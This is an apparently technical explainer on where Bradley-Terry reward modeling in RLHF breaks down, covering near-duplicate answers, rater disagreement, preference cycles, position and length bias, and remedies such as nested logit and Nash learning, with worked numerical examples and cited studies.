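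Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that near-duplicate answers can reverse a reward model's ranking. In their example, 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. If a question offers two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A logit model fitted to these choices scores the unpopular answer ln(4/3) = 0.29 above each popular one. If the question offers one answer of each kind, the fitted model correctly scores the popular one 0.41 higher.

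They also work out when this happens in general. Let ζ be the share of the starting model's answers that are of the popular kind. With K answers per question and unlimited data, the trained policy ends up giving only the unpopular kind if the popular kind's supporters make up less than

F = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

of the population. F is the average share of popular answers in the questions that offer both kinds. The logit model expects a kind of answer with no advantage to win in proportion to its share of the set, so it treats anything less as a sign of low utility. With ζ = 0.8, the thresholds are:

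| Answers per question | Support the popular kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

A starting model that already favours good answers therefore makes the problem worse.

Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on answers to one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated raters who preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's short ones about 70% of the time. When the raters chose between one answer from each model, the reward model trained on their choices picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When they chose among three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%. A logit fit would do the same, because the three similar GPT-4 answers would split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer would get 30%.

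Complete rankings can avoid the problem, depending on the loss. Suppose half the people rank A above both copies of B and half rank it below both. A is ahead of B in half the rankings, so rank-breaking correctly estimates a utility gap of zero. The full ranking loss puts A 0.25 below B because it also counts the choice for second place, which A always loses when a copy of B comes first. The full ranking loss is more efficient when the Plackett-Luce model holds, but rank-breaking is more robust here. Rank-breaking doesn't help if people report only the winner, because A then has twice as many recorded wins as each copy of B.

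The pilot study described earlier also tests for this failure, because it compares gaps fitted to pairs with gaps fitted to larger sets. In the example, 100 questions of each kind would give gaps of about 0 and 0.69, a difference of 2.4 standard errors. If longer lists only made people noisier, all the gaps would shrink by the same factor. If the gaps change by different factors, or in different directions, this suggests IIA fails.

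A similar check is appropriate for language models that supply preference labels. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) examines whether a judge's preference between A and B reverses when the third answer changes from C to D. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests language models on six axioms of rational choice and finds they do worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

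### Near-copies in 1.8 million votes

Near-copies cause trouble even when people see only two answers at a time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the model

log-odds that i beats j = k · (u(i) − u(j)),

where the multiplier k is 1 for unrelated models and can take a different value for each kind of relationship. The Bradley-Terry model requires k = 1 for every pair.

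| Relationship | Multiplier k, April 2023 to August 2024 | April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 untied votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

Correlated noise would explain this. Two similar models share many strengths and weaknesses, so a voter who likes one more than usual tends to like the other more than usual too. The shared part of the noise cancels when the two are compared directly, so less noise hides the real difference. If the noise of unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.47 between similar ones. Correlated noise would also explain Debreu's example, because B and B′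 appeal to the same people.

For versions of one model, the multiplier is 1.37 without ties and 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. The estimates from 2025 are imprecise because that dataset has only 135,634 votes. But the multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues changed the prompts, the time periods and the minimum number of votes.

The ordinary scores understate the better model's advantage when two models are related. On held-out votes, the predicted odds were roughly 9% closer to even than the actual odds. Adding four to six parameters removed about half of this error and barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters most to a lab releasing a new version, which wants to know how often the new version beats the old one. Two samples from one policy are even more closely related, but Bakshi and colleagues scored whole models, not individual answers, so they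 treat the consequences for reward models as a hypothesis.

They also tested sets of three answers, with language models as judges. When they pooled choices over prompts, a near-copy of an answer took its votes mostly from that answer. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges.

### People who disagree

Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer B to A by 3. Among all users, A wins

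0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6%

of comparisons. But average utility favours B, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. The sigmoid is to blame, since it flattens out for large gaps. A gap of 3 moves the win probability 45 points away from 50%, only about twice as far as a gap of 1. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for A's advantage runs from 0.06 to 0.14, while its true average advantage is −0.2.

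Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions. They prove that if all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the others. This order agrees with average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option's utility. But no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities under every kind of hidden context, even with unlimited comparisons.

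An option's Borda count also depends on which other options are in the data. In a simulated example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chooses the majority's favourite of two options, but switches to the other when the comparisons include a third.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on real data from HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on only the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on only the harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both.

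One proposed diagnostic for hidden context is a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. Its r² is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the means, and it falls when hidden context matters. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. A variant with a more flexible distribution reduced the jailbreak rate from 25% to 13% when the learner scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, but this lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

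If the learner has recorded who answered, it can fit the model separately to each group. In the 70–30 example, 100 comparisons from each group would typically give gaps of 1 and −3, which differ by more than seven standard errors. If the groups are unknown, the learner can ask people the same question twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. In this example, people would repeat their choice 70% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had the pooled gap.

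### How much utility disagreement can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility is lost when people disagree. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility that a policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. They assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and R in units of the noise.

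Suppose R = 5 and one answer, X, is worth 5 to 10% of users and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.22 to the remaining 90% and nothing to the first group. X then wins

0.1 × σ(5) + 0.9 × σ(−0.22) = 50%

of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The learner cannot tell which answer is X, although X has an average utility of 0.5 and the others have 0.2. With many answers to choose from, a guess will almost certainly miss X, which gives a distortion of about 2.5.

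For general R, the same construction shows that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(R/2) · (1 + e^{−R}) / (1 − e^{−R}).

The distortion of RLHF without a KL constraint is at most the square of this number.

| R | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with R. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve one common answer that the constraint prevents the policy from using much. The fit depends mainly on how the other answers do against the common one, and it ranks those others in the wrong order, but the policy must then choose among them.

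These are worst cases. The theory also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If they aren't, careful raters will appear to have strong preferences and careless raters weak ones.

### Cycles

Disagreement can also produce cycles. If a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. By symmetry, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under random models of people's preferences, that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three answers, only about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings give a cycle.

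Cycles do not seem to be the main problem in Chatbot Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow cycles predicted held-out votes hardly better than Bradley-Terry. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) reports that the Bradley-Terry ranking agreed with the majority results in 77% of triples in which one chatbot beat a second and the second beat a third. The other 23% need not be cycles, since chance can easily reverse the majority between two similar chatbots.

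A triad test compares all three pairs among three options. The weakest requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, is that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Many tests assume that this holds and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset will usually pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the assumption that transitivity fails. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from forcing the win probabilities to violate transitivity, and a value above 4.23 is evidence of transitivity at the 5% level.

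In the earlier data on A, B and C, with 73, 73 and 88 wins out of 100, the statistic is 44. If the win rates were 55%, 55% and 60%, the statistic would be only 2.0 with 100 comparisons per pair, but 6.0 with 300.

Besides transitivity, the logit model requires the gap between A and C to equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. In the same data, the sum and the direct estimate are both 1.99. But the standard error of their difference is 0.44, so 100 comparisons per pair would reliably reveal only a discrepancy well above 0.9. Most reward-model datasets contain no triads because each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the learner has to collect them specially.

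### Position, length and careless answers

The order in which people see two answers somewhat influences which one they prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset paper on human preferences, reports a difference of 5.1% between the first and second positions, in favour of the second. If this means that people choose the second of two equally good answers 52.55% of the time and the first 47.45%, being second adds about 0.10 units of utility. Some of the difference may arise because stronger models happened to write more of the second answers. The same paper cites position effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges in 2023.

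Showing the answers in random order removes nearly all the harm from position effects. With a true utility gap of 1 and a position effect of 0.10, the average win rate is 73.06%, compared with 73.11% without the position effect.

Length is harder to handle because people may want a longer answer. Arena's style control adds length and formatting to the regression as features. This separates their association with votes from the rest of the score, but the votes alone can't show whether people were right to prefer the longer answers. Raters with time to check the content could help settle that.

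Some training methods also add their own length bias. Xu and colleagues analyse one whose reward is the log of an answer's probability under the policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea the model can express in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one it can express in 100. The reward applies to each wording separately, so the trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Longer ideas usually have more possible wordings, which gives them an unfair advantage.

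Careless raters do less damage if their mistakes are random. If half the raters have twice the noise of the others, the model estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.74 but still gets the order right. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. That doesn't prove the remaining raters were right, since people with unusual views may also have been more likely to be removed. A developer should fit the model with and without the inconsistent raters and examine the answers whose order changes.

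### Why good calibration is not enough

The simplest general check is to sort held-out comparisons by predicted probability and see whether, for example, options with a predicted 70% chance win 70% of the time. This check can miss every major failure described above:

- A fit to sets with near-duplicates predicts new sets of the same kind perfectly and fails only on pairs.
- A fit to the 70–30 population correctly predicts that A wins 52.6% of comparisons.
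- In the cycle, the fit predicts 50% for every pair, and the option shown first does win half the time if the order is random.

The learner should check calibration separately for different pairs of options, set sizes and groups of people. When the predicted probability is near 50%, an error of five percentage points equals two standard errors after about 400 comparisons, so checking ten categories takes about 4,000 comparisons.

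### Remedies and their cost

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise hardly changes the predictions for pairs, and it doesn't solve the duplicates problem if the noise is still independent. The same limit applies to Alovisetti and colleagues' method, which recovers the order of utilities for any log-concave noise.

A nested logit model allows similar options to share noise. The learner puts them in a group, or nest, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Within a nest, the utility gap counts as 1/λ times as large. If A, B and B′ have equal utility and the copies share a nest, people choose A with probability

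1 / (1 + 2^λ).

The model predicts that A is chosen 33% of the time when λ = 1, which is the ordinary logit model, and that this share approaches 50% as λ approaches 0. The multiplier of 1.37 in the Arena data corresponds to λ = 0.73, so A would be chosen 38% of the time if the model also holds for sets of three.

The nested model adds few parameters, but they are hard to estimate from pairs because similar options tend to have small gaps. For a gap of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1.37, the effect reaches two standard errors only after about 800 direct comparisons, even if the gap is already known exactly. Choices from larger sets that deliberately include near-copies would provide better evidence. The learner must also decide in advance which options belong together.

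A mixed logit model gives different people different utilities. If the groups are known, the learner needs enough data from each one. Fitting a group with 5% of the raters therefore takes 20 times as many comparisons in total as a single pooled fit of the same precision. Unknown groups are harder to learn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices cannot identify them, and that people must rank at least three answers to do so. Gölz and colleagues note that several comparisons by the same person could in principle help, because that person's choices are correlated. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to choices made by language models and shows that cycles in pooled choices can come from several orderings that are each consistent.

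The learner can also avoid fitting a single utility. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, it would give each answer a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a KL constraint. Like every other method, it still can't find X in their example.

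Dropping the utility also means dropping the rule that links one pair's odds to another's, so with 100 answers there are 4,950 pairwise probabilities to learn instead of 99 utility gaps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn from m answers. Its bound is proportional to m(m − 1)/2 when the learner picks pairs at random, but only to m − 1 when one answer in each pair comes from the current policy. The bound's constants are large, so with four answers, one group and 10,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees only that no fixed mix of answers beats the policy more than 69% of the time.

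Their method also covers many overlapping groups at once, with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. In an experiment with comparisons simulated from people's real ratings of four coffees, the method lowered the average distortion in the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

### When a wrong model still gives the right order

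Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model often only has to put answers in the right order. A developer who picks the best of several answers will pick the same one under any increasing function of the true reward, so the predicted win probabilities can be wrong without changing the pick. Many models of human error would then be acceptable, as long as people make fewer mistakes when the answers differ more in true reward.

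Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees with enough of the noisy labels must also get the true order mostly right, but their theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels. In one of their examples, raters label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect reward model would agree with just 67.5% of the labels. The theorem on Borda counts gives firmer support because it guarantees the right order for many kinds of noise, provided the noise has the same distribution for every option and the learner compares all pairs equally often.

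The same reasoning suggests a simpler way to train. Sun and colleagues fit an ordinary classifier that sees one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, then use the classifier's score as the reward. The method needs no new labels, but if some answers were compared with weaker alternatives than others were, their scores will be too high.

This defence has limits. When people disagree, the fitted order can differ from the order of average utilities, as in the 70–30 example. Near-duplicates in larger sets can reverse the order too. The sizes of the gaps also matter when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, because the policy weights answers by exp(reward/β). If every gap is 1.37 times too large, the effect is the same as reducing β by 27%, and the developer can correct it by raising β. But no single β corrects all the gaps if only some are too large.
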